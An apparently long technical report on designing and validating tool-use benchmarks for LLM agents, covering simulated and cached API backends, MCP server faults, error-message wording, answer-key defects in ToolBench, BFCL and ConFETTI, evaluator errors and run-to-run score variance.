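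The team also ran models on 158 new requests with three backends: the real APIs, GPT-4o as a simulator, and MirrorAPI. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o were much lower. This is better evidence than BLEU because it shows whether the backend changes the scores, which is what matters for a benchmark. But the team kept only requests whose APIs had all worked, so the comparison doesn't cover outages. They also acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't simulate connection failures.

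MirrorAPI also needed more training before it could imitate StableToolBench's APIs well. On a sample of calls from that benchmark's cache, its BLEU score rose from 27.1 to 84.9 after further training on the cache. A builder who wants a faithful imitation of an API therefore needs to record plenty of its responses while the API still works.

Simulation may also have changed which search method looked best. In the 2024 results, models that could backtrack scored much higher than those that followed one path. With the retrained simulator, GPT-4o scored 30.9% with backtracking and 32.0% without. The MirrorAPI paper suggests this is because fewer APIs failed, which left less for backtracking to fix. If so, some of backtracking's earlier advantage came from ToolBench's outages.

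### How simulation can hide a documentation defect

A simulator that has only the documentation has to make up the service's data, such as which hotel rooms are free tonight. It also has to guess any rules that the documentation omits, and it repeats any rules that are wrong in the documentation.

If an API returns prices in cents but its documentation says dollars, a model that relies on the documentation will report the price of an $8.50 sandwich as $850 when it uses the live service. A simulator that follows the same documentation would return 8.50, so the model's answer would look right and the test would miss the defect. The model would still fail in real use.

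The same could happen with the Walk Score listing, whose misplaced movie categories might lead a simulator to accept "movie" as a format and reject "json".

Recorded calls reduce this risk, because a few real prices would show that the API uses cents. But the usual cleaning steps can remove this evidence. For MirrorAPI's training data, GPT-4o filtered out responses that didn't match the documentation, because so much of the documentation was poor that the mismatches could harm training. This probably made MirrorAPI more consistent, but it also trained the model to simulate APIs as if they behave as documented.

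Simulating APIs is especially risky in an experiment on documentation. If the tested model and the simulator both read the documentation, correcting a description can change how the API behaves as well as how the model understands it. The backend should run on code that doesn't depend on the description, as in SPRING-5, or the simulator should at least read the same text throughout.

### Keeping only the APIs that work

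Instead of simulating broken APIs, a builder can remove them. Several teams have done this with ToolBench or with the marketplace behind it, and their counts vary widely:

| Project | How the team checked the APIs | APIs kept |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, 2023 | Removed those that failed, were slow or returned junk | 16,464 |
| StableToolBench, early 2024 | Had a model write a call to each and sorted the responses by keywords | 7,311 succeeded |
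| MirrorAPI, 2025 | Tested newly collected APIs and recorded many calls to each | About 7,500 |
| ToolGrad, 2025 | Removed poorly described APIs, then allowed up to ten attempts to get one usable response | 15,368 |
| Trace-Free+, 2026 | Had an agent test each provider and record examples | 5,576 |

The most surprising count comes from *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025). Its method creates training data from successful calls, so it first needs a set of working APIs. The 15,368 that passed its filter are 93% of ToolBench's collection, although more than half of the calls had failed in 2024. Allowing ten attempts will let some APIs pass that fail on the first, and fixing the errors in ToolBench's software would let more pass. Neither explains how services that no longer existed could pass. Some calls may have gone to a simulated server, which can respond for a dead service. Elsewhere,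 the paper gives the size of the API database as 8,000, which is closer to the counts from StableToolBench and MirrorAPI.

Guo and colleagues, who built the description rewriter Trace-Free+, count 5,576 "tools". ToolBench uses that word for groups of APIs, but it has only 3,451 groups, so the 5,576 must be individual APIs. Guo and colleagues reserved 4,585 of them for testing because these appeared in StableToolBench's test requests, and used the other 991 for training. Since the total depends on how they planned to use the APIs, it isn't an estimate of how much of the marketplace still worked in 2026.

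Because of these differences, the table can't be read as a history of RapidAPI's decline. A builder who reports a count should say whether it refers to APIs, groups of APIs or calls, and give the date, the number of attempts and the definition of success. The builder also needs to say whether the calls reached the live service.

Filters can also discard working APIs because their documentation is bad. In most of these checks, a language model wrote the test calls from the documentation, so if the documentation omits a required parameter, the call fails and the API looks broken. Removing these APIs leaves the benchmark with better documentation than agents will find in use. Before removing an API, a builder should try a call from the provider's own examples.

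An API that worked when the builder checked it can also be down when someone runs the benchmark. The simplest protection is to save, for each API, one call that should always succeed, and to run it immediately before and after every evaluation. If the call fails, the results for tasks using that API are doubtful.

### Faults in MCP servers

MCP servers add another possible point of failure to a benchmark, since many are programs that the tester has to install. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 407 bug reports about MCP functions from public repositories. About 32% of the faults concerned how servers define and run their tools, 29% the connection between the server and the application using it, 27% the server's installation and environment, and 7% documentation. These are shares of reported bugs in Python projects, so they don't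 show how often a tool call fails.

Many of these faults, such as a missing software package, a wrong file path or a server that works on Linux but not Windows, would stop a benchmark before the model had done anything. Updates that broke existing code caused about one in six of the dependency problems. A builder can prevent many of these failures by distributing the servers in a container with fixed software versions, but this doesn't protect against changes in the online services the servers call.

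Other faults appear only after a call seems to have worked. When Taraghi and colleagues surveyed MCP developers, two thirds had encountered poor handling of tool responses, more than had encountered any other fault. A response might be too large for the model or in a format that the application can't read. The researchers also found tools that recorded an operation as successful when it had changed nothing. A benchmark that checks only the response would miss this, so the builder should also check the database or file that the tool was supposed to change.

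### Which failures belong in the test

Agents encounter outages in real use, so recovering from them is a useful skill. Accidental outages are a poor test of it, because one model may hit an outage that is over when another model runs an hour later. To test recovery, a benchmark builder should choose the failure in advance, give it to every model, and make sure there is a correct response that the evaluator will accept.

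| Failure | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planned timeout that clears on the second call | Include it in a recovery test | Every model gets it, and a retry works |
| An expired login when the agent has a login tool and the password | Include it in a recovery test | The agent can fix it |
| An old population figure with its year in the response | Include it in a recovery test | The agent can see that the figure is old |
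| The same figure with no date and no other source | Correct it | The agent has no reason to doubt it |
| A service that has closed since the builder wrote the task | Replace the service or drop the task | The task is no longer solvable |
| A quota that earlier runs used up | Restore it and rerun | The result depends on who went first |
| A server that won't start because a package is missing | Fix it and rerun | The agent never had a working tool |

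A closed service can still be part of a recovery test if the evaluator accepts an honest report that the information is unavailable. The builder has to set this rule before the test. Otherwise an agent that reports the outage fails, and one that makes up a plausible figure may pass.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers a well-controlled way to run such a test. It records an agent's normal run, including every tool response, then repeats the run but keeps every response the same except one, which it changes to a timeout, for example. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the live tool. A developer can then add a fix, such as an automatic retry, and run the same failure again.

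Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault, including several kinds of security attack. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. All five did worst when the tool returned bad data without an error. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, and the altered response gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with its year. Three agents reported it as current, and the other two gave about 1.43 billion. With automatic retries, the weakest agent went from passing three of the ten timeout scenarios to all ten, but from four to three on outdated data. Retrying doesn't help if the tool returns the same old figure each time. They wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, so these may not be typical of what agents meet in use.

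In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) sorted 57,240 discussions from 1,774 MCP repositories and built a program that introduces faults in the proportions reported there. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, 19% were incorrect or malformed responses, and 10% were delays or calls that never returned. On 25 tasks from MCP-Bench, these faults lowered the average completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Scores fell most on tasks with live data. A task on video game trends lost 97% of its score, while unit conversion lost only 19%. In one unit-conversion run, the agent did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

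The proportions may be realistic, but the overall severity is not an estimate of everyday reliability. Developers are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that disappears, and 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe it as a stress test. Each task also used only one server, so when a tool failed permanently, the agent may often have had no other way to get the data. The drop in scores shows how much agents depend on working tools, but it's unclear how much of the drop a better agent could have avoided.

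The experiment also compared two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. When tools failed, the larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. However, the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate advantage, and both models came from the same family, so this is weak evidence about whether larger models recover better in general.

### Error messages as part of the interface

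The wording of an error message can heavily affect whether an agent recovers. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers for *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026). Of these, 949 include a suggested next step, but about half of those steps may be impossible for the caller. For example, one server's login error includes an instruction to run a command in a terminal, but an agent that can only call tools has no terminal.

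Xu and Wu then took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, made one call fail, and continued from the same point with different messages. The table shows how often, on average, five OpenAI models completed the task after two kinds of failure.

| Error message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed" | 61% | 59% |
| The cause only | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and a step that the agent can't take | 45% | 8% |
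| The cause and a general instruction to log in again or wait | 84% | 6% |
| The cause and the name of the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

The error message made little difference when the failure was the model's own mistake, such as a missing field, because the mistake was visible in the call. The models relied on the message for problems that weren't visible there, such as an expired login or a limit in force.

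The result for rate limits needs careful interpretation because an immediate retry worked in the experiment but might fail on a real service. An agent that reads "Wait before retrying", has no way to wait, and returns to the user is arguably behaving sensibly, but the test counts this as a failure. "Operation failed" did better than an accurate explanation, probably because it gave the models no reason not to retry.

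Error messages can also change how two models compare. When the message for an expired login gave only the cause, GPT-5.5 recovered in 76% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, in 75%. When the message also gave the terminal command, GPT-5.5 recovered in 58% and Astra in 6%. Astra usually stopped and left the login to the user, although it had a login tool. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally. There were only 24 scenarios of this kind, but the gap is too large to be noise.

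Error messages in a benchmark need the same care as tool descriptions. The builder should save their exact text, give every model the same version, and report any changes. A simulator that invents its own error messages may make recovering from errors much easier or much harder than it is with the real service.

### Live, cached, simulated and sandboxed backends

A benchmark builder has to choose where the API responses come from. One option is a sandboxed backend, which is working software written or copied for the test, with its own data that the builder can reset.

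| Backend | Stability | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Low, since services and data change | High, including real faults | Little to build, but needs accounts, quotas and constant checking |
| Cached | High for calls already in the cache | High for recorded lookups, poor for actions that change data | Cheap to run after the recording |
| Simulated by a model | High availability, but responses may vary unless stored | Plausible, with invented data and possibly hidden defects | Little work per API, but a charge or computing time for each new call |
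| Sandboxed | High, since the builder controls the code and data | Depends on how closely it copies the real service | Expensive to build, cheap to run |

For tasks that change something, a sandbox is usually worth building, even though writing the APIs by hand can take months, as it did for API-Bank. A live service is better for testing whether an agent can handle current tools, but its scores should have a date, and comparisons should use runs from about the same time.

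A cache is the best choice for lookups with a limited range of likely calls. Simulation is useful for filling gaps in a large collection, especially when the benchmark tests whether the model picks a suitable API, but it's a poor way to judge whether the final answer is true. A benchmark can combine several backends, such as a sandbox for bookings and a cache for exchange rates.

When an API fails by accident, the builder should rerun or remove the affected task for every model. Removing it only for the model that hit the outage would give the models different tests. Errors that a model caused, such as sending an invalid date, should still count against it. Repeating the saved call that should always succeed helps to distinguish these errors from API failures.

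A benchmark that mixes real and simulated responses should report each model's share of both. On StableToolBench, the original version of GPT-3.5 got about 97% of its responses from the cache when it could backtrack, while a later version got 76%. The later version's other calls went to live APIs or the simulator, so the benchmark's backend was somewhat different for the two versions.

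## Writing tasks and answer keys from API documentation

Once the APIs work and a backend is in place, the builder can start writing tasks. A person or language model writing tasks usually works from the documentation, so a defect in the documentation can end up in the request, the answer key or both.

The Walk Score listing, with its misplaced movie categories and no mention that the service covers only the United States and Canada, could easily cause this. Suppose a builder gives the listing to a language model and asks for a plausible user request. The model writes, "I may rent a flat on Brick Lane in London. How walkable is it?" The service has no score for London. The builder then asks for the correct call, and the model supplies the address, some coordinates from memory and "movie" as the format, which together become the answer key. A tested model now fails if it leaves out the format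 or truthfully reports that it couldn't get a score.

In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examined data that ChatGPT had written for ToolBench and ToolAlpaca and found no invalid function or parameter names. The mistakes they found, which a parser can't detect, were in what the requests asked for, which calls the answers included and what values those calls passed.

ToolBench's instructions made some of these mistakes likely. Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to make up values for required parameters, such as IP addresses and coordinates, and to name an exact road and district instead of writing "an address". This helps make requests specific, but an invented value may not exist in the service's data. The instructions also ruled out any request that used only one API, which encourages a model to add a task that no user would want. Afterward, the team removed requests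 that listed APIs outside the supplied set and kept only those for which ChatGPT completed a solution. Neither step ensures that a request makes sense or that the arguments are correct.

### Six criteria for a sound task

Iskander and colleagues defined three criteria for the request and three for the calls that are supposed to fulfil it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
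| Specificity | The request contains every detail the tools need | A user asks about the films of "a famous actor" without naming one |
| Coherence | The parts of the request belong together, in a sensible order | A user asks for details of all NBA players and a random Chuck Norris joke |
| Solvability | The tools supplied can do what the user asks | A user wants to create a temporary email address, but the tools only list email domains and fetch messages |
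| Parameter alignment | The arguments match the request, with none missing or invented | A user wants a logo for a blog called The Creative Mind, and the call leaves the name empty |
| Sufficiency | The calls do everything the user asked | A user wants a video made from fashion images, and the calls fetch the images and some trending videos |
| Minimality | The calls include nothing unnecessary | A user wants NBA news, and the calls also fetch financial news |

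A vague request can lead to wrong arguments in the answer key. In one example, a user asks for the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the answer key gives San Francisco as the location. An evaluator that compares a model's calls with the answer key would fail every model that didn't guess the same city. Iskander and colleagues found that answers to vague requests were more likely to contain wrong arguments, although many ToolBench answers also contained wrong values where the request had clearly stated the right ones.

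Some of these failures matter more than others. A request for basketball players and a joke is odd, but a model can fulfil it. An unnecessary call in the answer key does no harm if the evaluator checks only the final answer. A wrong argument in the key is worse, because an evaluator that compares calls will fail a model that used the right one. A vague request can be useful for testing whether an agent asks for the missing detail, but then the evaluator has to accept a question as a correct response.

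### How many training examples fail

Iskander and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo check about 125,000 of ToolBench's training examples and 4,200 of ToolAlpaca's against the six criteria. The table gives the percentage that failed.

| Criterion | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment | 47.9% | 33.1% |
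| Sufficiency | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one of the six | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The checker was a weak model by current standards. When the researchers asked it to judge specificity directly, it was right on 54% of hand-labelled ToolBench examples, little better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when they had it fill in each parameter from the request and mark those it couldn't find as missing.

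To test the overall estimate, the researchers labelled 50 examples from each dataset by hand. In 86% of the ToolBench examples and 76% of the ToolAlpaca examples, the checker agreed with them about whether there was any error. It follows from the published accuracy figures that the researchers found errors in 42 of the 50 ToolBench examples. This is 84%, the same as the automated estimate for ToolBench, which therefore looks about right.

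ToolAlpaca's error rate is less certain. The same calculation gives errors in 29 of its 50 examples, or 58%, well above the automated estimate of 44.8%. But the checker flagged 35 of those 50, a much higher share than in the dataset as a whole, so the sample may have been unusually bad. The checker also raised false alarms, such as flagging as incoherent a ToolAlpaca request from a user who was going to a park and wanted to know about bus stops within 300 meters. The true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than 44.8%.

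ToolBench is clearly worse than ToolAlpaca, but its documentation may not be the main reason. Its tasks need up to five calls, while ToolAlpaca's need one or two, and every extra call is another chance for a mistake. If each call had a 20% chance of containing an error, 20% of answers to one-call tasks and 59% of answers to four-call tasks would contain at least one error, regardless of the documentation's quality.

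Iskander and colleagues name both the longer tasks and the unclear documentation as possible causes, but their comparison can't separate the two. The scores on each criterion suggest that length and odd combinations of tools explain a good part of the gap. ToolBench did much worse on coherence and minimality, which are easy to satisfy when a task has only one step. It differed by only three points on specificity, where I would expect unclear documentation to matter. A better test would have one model write tasks of the same length from the original and the corrected documentation.

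### Repairing ToolBench's test set

Errors in a benchmark's test set affect every score, while errors in its training examples affect scores only through the models trained on them. People had already checked ToolAlpaca's test set, but nobody had checked ToolBench's 1,100 test requests, which ChatGPT also wrote. These requests have no answer calls because the evaluator judges the result, so only the first three criteria apply.

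Five annotators inspected 674 of the requests. They found that 27.6% lacked specificity, 21.5% lacked coherence and 32.7% were unsolvable. They rewrote the requests they could repair and discarded the other 37.7%, leaving 420.

In the original version of one rewritten request, a user planning a family movie night wanted some classic films on YouTube, a playlist of soundtracks and the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. In the new version, the user is learning to program and wants YouTube videos about C++, an MP3 of one video and the latest versions of the same three languages. The new request is coherent and includes the details the tools need. But the annotators, much like ChatGPT, started from the available APIs and looked for a story to connect them, so the task is now valid but still uncommon.

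People can also disagree about whether a task is sound. The paper's researchers did the annotation themselves, and before dividing up the work they labelled the same 20 training examples. Their agreement was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and only 0.41 for solvability, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Poor documentation probably contributed to the disagreement. If a tool's description reads only "get email data", one person may assume that the tool can search an inbox and another may not.

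### When an impossible task counts as a pass

How an unsolvable task affects a score depends on the scoring rule. ToolBench's evaluator, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged both whether a task was solvable and whether the model's answer solved it. According to Guo and colleagues, who studied this scoring method for StableToolBench, a task judged unsolvable counted as a pass regardless of the answer.

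Qin and colleagues' written rules were stricter. On an unsolvable task, a model passed if it gave up or explained that it couldn't help, but failed if it made up a success. It could also pass a solvable task without solving it if it had tried all the APIs and received nothing useful.

Giving credit for an honest refusal is reasonable, but both versions depend on the evaluator to recognize an impossible task, and both can raise a benchmark's scores as its APIs get worse. If half of the services don't work as described, many more tasks become unsolvable, and a model passes those tasks by giving up.

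Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on 200 ToolBench requests, three times along a single path and three times with backtracking.

| | Single path | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 23 to 40 | 54 to 68 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 16 to 20 | 17 to 22 |
| Pass rate | 31.5% to 37.5% | 46.5% to 55.0% |

All six runs used the same tasks, so the number of unsolvable ones shouldn't have changed. On average, the backtracking runs each had about 33 more passes, but the evaluator also labeled about 30 more tasks unsolvable in them. The number of solved answers hardly differed. Nearly all of backtracking's lead in this test therefore seems to have come from the evaluator labeling the same tasks differently across runs.

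Backtracking may have helped, although ToolBench's original pass rate was poor evidence that it did. When Guo and colleagues used a fixed set of tasks and GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator, backtracking raised a GPT-3.5 model's average score from 46.6% to 63.0%.

A builder who wants to test whether agents recognize impossible tasks should create them deliberately. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took solvable tasks, identified the tools each one depended on and removed those tools from the catalogue, so that the correct response was to stop. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. Some of the others may have been solvable another way, so a builder has to check tasks meant to be impossible as carefully as ordinary ones.

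### Filtering tasks by vote

StableToolBench removed ToolBench's unsolvable tasks in advance. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 label each of the 1,100 test requests as solvable or unsolvable. They kept 765, or 70%, and scored every model on that fixed list, so the evaluator no longer decided which tasks were possible.

The three models had to reject a request if it contained invalid information, such as a malformed email address, or lacked something the tools needed, such as the name of a restaurant. Iskander and colleagues counted a missing name as a failure of specificity, not solvability. The two teams' figures for unsolvable tasks, 30% and 32.7%, therefore measure different things.

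On 100 tasks that people had also labelled, Claude 2's votes were right 71% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo's 80% and Gemini Pro's 82%. If the models made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of the three would be right about 87% of the time.

The models probably made many of the same mistakes, because all three judged the tasks from text and none called an API. If a description falsely promises a feature, all three may accept a task that needs it. For example, they would have no reason to reject the London request if they saw only Walk Score's marketplace listing. If a description is too vague, all three may reject a task that the API can handle. The filter is therefore better at finding missing information in a request than false information in the documentation.

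It is also unclear how many votes a task needed. The StableToolBench paper requires "more than two" models to consider a task solvable, which would mean all three models. Guo and colleagues' project page describes a majority vote, which would take only two. Requiring all three would keep fewer unsolvable tasks but discard more solvable ones.

The filter also changed the mix of tasks. It kept 79% of the requests that involve one of ToolBench's groups of APIs but only 58% of those that combine several. Many of the combined requests were probably impossible, but removing them also removes some of the benchmark's longest tasks.

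ToolBench also shortens API responses, which could make some tasks unsolvable in a way that the documentation wouldn't reveal. To fit long responses into a model's context, Qin and colleagues removed fields that ChatGPT classified as unimportant and, if a response was still too long, cut it after 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Their human reviewers found that the shortened responses kept the important information. But if a user asks for the last entry in a long list, the API could return it and the cut could remove it. Whether a task is solvable therefore has to be judged from the responses that the tested model will receive.

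### Defects in tasks from people

Human-written tasks avoid some of these problems, but people make mistakes as well. ConFETTI, a 2025 benchmark, has 109 conversations written by human annotators, with 506 points where a model should call a function. *Switchcraft* (2026), a Microsoft paper on sending each tool request to a suitable model, describes a review of all 506. GPT-5 compared each answer key with the conversation and flagged those that looked wrong. A person then accepted the suggested correction, rejected it or edited the entry.

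The reviewers corrected 71 keys, or 14%. In one conversation, the user wanted the balance of a savings account, but the key had the number of the checking account. In another, the user wanted an appointment at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time, but the key had 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20.

The reviewers also clarified 86 conversations, 85 of them because a date was incomplete. A user might ask to fly on December 25, while the answer key required December 25, 2023. The year probably seemed obvious when the annotators wrote the conversation, but a model tested in 2026 could reasonably choose another. In total, the reviewers changed 138 of the 506 entries, or 27%.

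More errors may remain, because the person never saw the entries that GPT-5 marked correct. When eight models were later tested on 52 of the entries, none gave the expected answer on 17 of them. Those 17 entries may be difficult, or their answer keys may still be wrong.

Huang found similar defects in the user-contributed part of BFCL, even though the benchmark's team had cleaned it. Huang tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol on 323 requests for 20 functions. On 121 requests, neither model's call matched the answer key. Huang read all 121 and assigned a cause to each mismatch.

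| Cause | Requests |
|---|---|
| The description recommends a value that the declared type forbids | 50 |
| The models add an optional argument that the user didn't ask for | 20 |
| The date has no year | 10 |
| The key writes the same kind of place name in two ways | 10 |
| The key requires a value that the request doesn't contain | 8 |
| The key requires a parameter that the schema doesn't declare | 7 |
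| The key requires a value that the schema's own list excludes | 4 |
| The models work out a date wrongly | 4 |
| The documentation doesn't give the form of a value | 2 |
| The models choose the wrong function | 2 |
| Other disagreements about a value | 4 |

The undeclared parameter is `nickname`, in the function `add_postgres_server`. The answer key requires it, and the user supplies a nickname in seven of the eight test requests, but a model that follows the schema can't send it. Rewriting the description wouldn't help, so the builder has to add the parameter to the schema or remove it from the key.

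The 50 conflicts between a description and a type are less obvious. For example, one function that looks up songs requires an integer for its `year` parameter, but the description tells the caller to use "dontcare" to include songs from any year. The models often used such words where a parameter accepted text, but never where it required a number or a true-or-false value. Since they couldn't send "dontcare" for `year`, they made up a year or sent 0.

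These tasks were still solvable because the key always accepted a call that left the parameter out as well, but the description doesn't mention this option. BFCL doesn't run the calls in this part, so a model gets no error message and no second attempt. The builder could fix the problem by replacing the sentence about "dontcare" with "Omit this parameter to include songs from any year."

I think some of the other failures come from the models. In ten requests, a user asks for a therapist in a named city, and both models restrict the search to therapists who accept insurance. The documentation doesn't say when to use this filter, but the user didn't ask for it, and it could hide suitable therapists.

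About a third of the failures came from the requests and keys themselves. Incomplete dates, inconsistent place names, unstated values, the undeclared parameter and excluded values account for 39 of the 323 requests (12%). For example, one key requires "Vancouver" and another "Sydney, AU", so no single rule in the documentation could fit both. A model's score on such requests depends partly on whether it guesses what the key's writer had in mind.

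On 78 of the 121 requests, the two models made exactly the same call, which was marked wrong under the answer key. Huang takes this as a sign that the models read the text in the same way and weren't guessing. The evidence would be stronger if the models came from different companies, since models from the same family may share tendencies. Even so, when several models give the same rejected answer, the key is worth checking for errors.

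The format of a key can also cause scoring errors. *Switchcraft* describes a BFCL task in which the correct argument was a list of lists. BFCL's keys put all acceptable values for an argument in a list, so the evaluator treated the inner lists as alternatives and rejected an answer identical to the key. In another task, the key included page 0 of the results, and the evaluator failed a model that left the page out, even though the documentation gives 0 as the default.

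Huang made a similar mistake while scoring BFCL. The first version of the scoring program rejected the number 2019 when the key contained the text "2019", even though the schema required a number. It marked 15 calls wrong for following the schema. Fixing this raised the score with the original documentation from 55.1% to 59.1%, a larger change than many documentation repairs produce.

### Writing and checking one task

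A builder can catch most of these defects before testing any models. The procedure below assumes that the documentation is correct and the APIs work. Its example is a repaired version of the Walk Score request: "How walkable is the area around 1119 8th Avenue South in Seattle?"

1. Write down what the user wants before choosing the calls. Remove any part of the request that is there only to use another API.
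2. List every argument that the calls need and where its value comes from. In the example, the user gives the address, a geocoding tool supplies the coordinates and the benchmark's software adds the API key. If a value has no source, add it to the request or add a tool that provides it.
3. Give full dates in the request, or put the current date in the prompt. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, rules out any dependence on real clocks or changing outside data unless the benchmark fixes them in advance.
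4. Make the calls and build the key from the responses, not from the documentation alone. Save the responses in the form that the tested models will see.
5. Add missing calls and remove unnecessary ones. The annotators of *ComplexFuncBench* (2025) did this for 100 tasks and kept the shortest correct sequence for each. They also removed tools with overlapping functions, so that only one choice was right. This simplifies scoring but makes choosing a tool easier, so a builder who wants to test that choice should keep the similar tools and accept every correct one.
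6. List the acceptable variations, such as "Ave S" for "Avenue South", independent calls in a different order and optional parameters left at their defaults.
7. Use a program to check that the schema declares every parameter in the key and allows its value. This would have caught the undeclared `nickname`. Then submit the key to the evaluator as if it were a model's answer, and make sure it passes.
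8. Give the request and the model's documentation to a second person who hasn't seen the key. If that person makes different calls, find out whether the request, the documentation or the key is responsible.
9. Have several models from different companies attempt the task several times. As *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, points out, one matching answer is evidence that the task has a valid solution, while repeated failure can mean that it is either hard or invalid. Read every task that no model solves. Read a sample of the solved ones too, since a model may repeat the mistake of whoever wrote the key.
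10. Correct or remove a faulty task for every model, and publish the change. Then compare the remaining tasks with the original set to see whether the long ones have disappeared. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, suggests a useful measure for this, which is how many different sequences of tools the answer keys contain.

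## Checking that a score reflects tool use

Even with sound tasks and working APIs, an evaluator can fail an agent that completed the task or pass one that did nothing. Benchmark builders can look for such mistakes by having experts review the verdicts, running the same test several times and testing agents that should fail. Huang ran three more checks on SPRING-5 to see whether its tasks could still measure the effect of documentation.

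### Having experts review the verdicts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge agents' attempts at 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts saw the request, every call and response, the changes to the data and the agent's final reply. They disagreed with the evaluator on 92 tasks.

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Agent | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
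|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Compares databases and checks the reply | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL, fourth version | Compares calls and simulated systems | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The error in a benchmark's score can be much smaller than these rates, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. On τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, the experts found eight wrong failures and three wrong passes. Correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by five tasks out of 112, or 4.5 points. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the other three benchmarks.

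BFCL's evaluator wrongly failed some attempts because it compared details that didn't matter to the task. In 50 multi-turn tasks that the team examined more closely, the evaluator failed 25 attempts, 20 of them because the simulated system's final state didn't match the expected one. In some of those 20, the agent had skipped a required action, but in others the only difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request.

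The paper's most detailed example is a customer who wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It also makes all five expected calls and leaves the database in the right state. The evaluator fails it anyway because it searches the reply for "1628", and it would have passed an agent that gave that wrong total. According to Vaghasiya and colleagues, the $1,628 in the answer key includes the reservations that the customer asked to cancel.

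The paper labels this a τ²-bench retail task, but it concerns flights and presumably comes from the airline set. The evaluator's mistake is the same either way, but it is unclear whether this attempt is one of the 11 disagreements in the table.

The paper's example of a wrong pass is less convincing. A customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without trying to return anything. The database stays unchanged, as the answer key requires, so the agent passes. The experts called this a failure. But the key may require no change because the shop's policy forbids the returns, in which case the transfer may have been correct. The paper doesn't address this possibility.

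The audit has other limits. It used one agent per benchmark, and a different agent might have exposed different mistakes. The gap between 9.8% on τ²-bench and 30.5% on LiveMCPBench could partly reflect the two agents. The team reviewed all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks and nearly all of the retail tasks, but only a fraction of BFCL and MCP-Atlas. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose those tasks, and one passage describes experts inspecting "each flagged instance". If the team selected suspicious verdicts first, the rates for those two benchmarks are too high. The paper also doesn't report how often the experts agreed before resolving their differences.

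Vaghasiya and colleagues are also promoting their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the data first and uses a model judge only for matters such as the quality of the agent's communication. Experts agreed with 95.5% of its verdicts on 70 tasks and six models. The team acknowledges that the tasks and models differ from those in the audit, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

An evaluator can agree with experts 95.5% of the time and still distort a comparison between models. In all 19 disagreements, Tool-Veritas failed an attempt that the experts considered successful. Six of these attempts were by GPT-4o mini and none were by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the benchmark put Sonnet ahead by 66 tasks to 58, while the experts put it ahead by only 66 to 64. A builder who checks an evaluator should have experts review attempts by several models, and should report the disagreements for each model.

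Expert review can find wrong answer keys, unfair failures and undeserved passes if the experts agree on what counts as success. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark for data pipelines, experts examined 30 columns of data whose answers looked wrong. On average, two experts agreed 57.8% of the time, so the team removed the columns instead of correcting them.

Reviewing tasks is more useful before a benchmark is released. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand after running automatic checks and found 101 that still needed correcting. A person using the same kind of tool calls also completed selected tasks that every model had failed, which showed that those tasks were solvable.

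### Running the same test again

An expert who reads one attempt can't tell whether the agent would succeed again. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5.4 points.

The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which tends to widen with more runs. If two equally good agents varied this much and ran once each, their scores would differ by at least five points about half the time. Averaging nine runs would reduce the standard deviation to 1.8 points.

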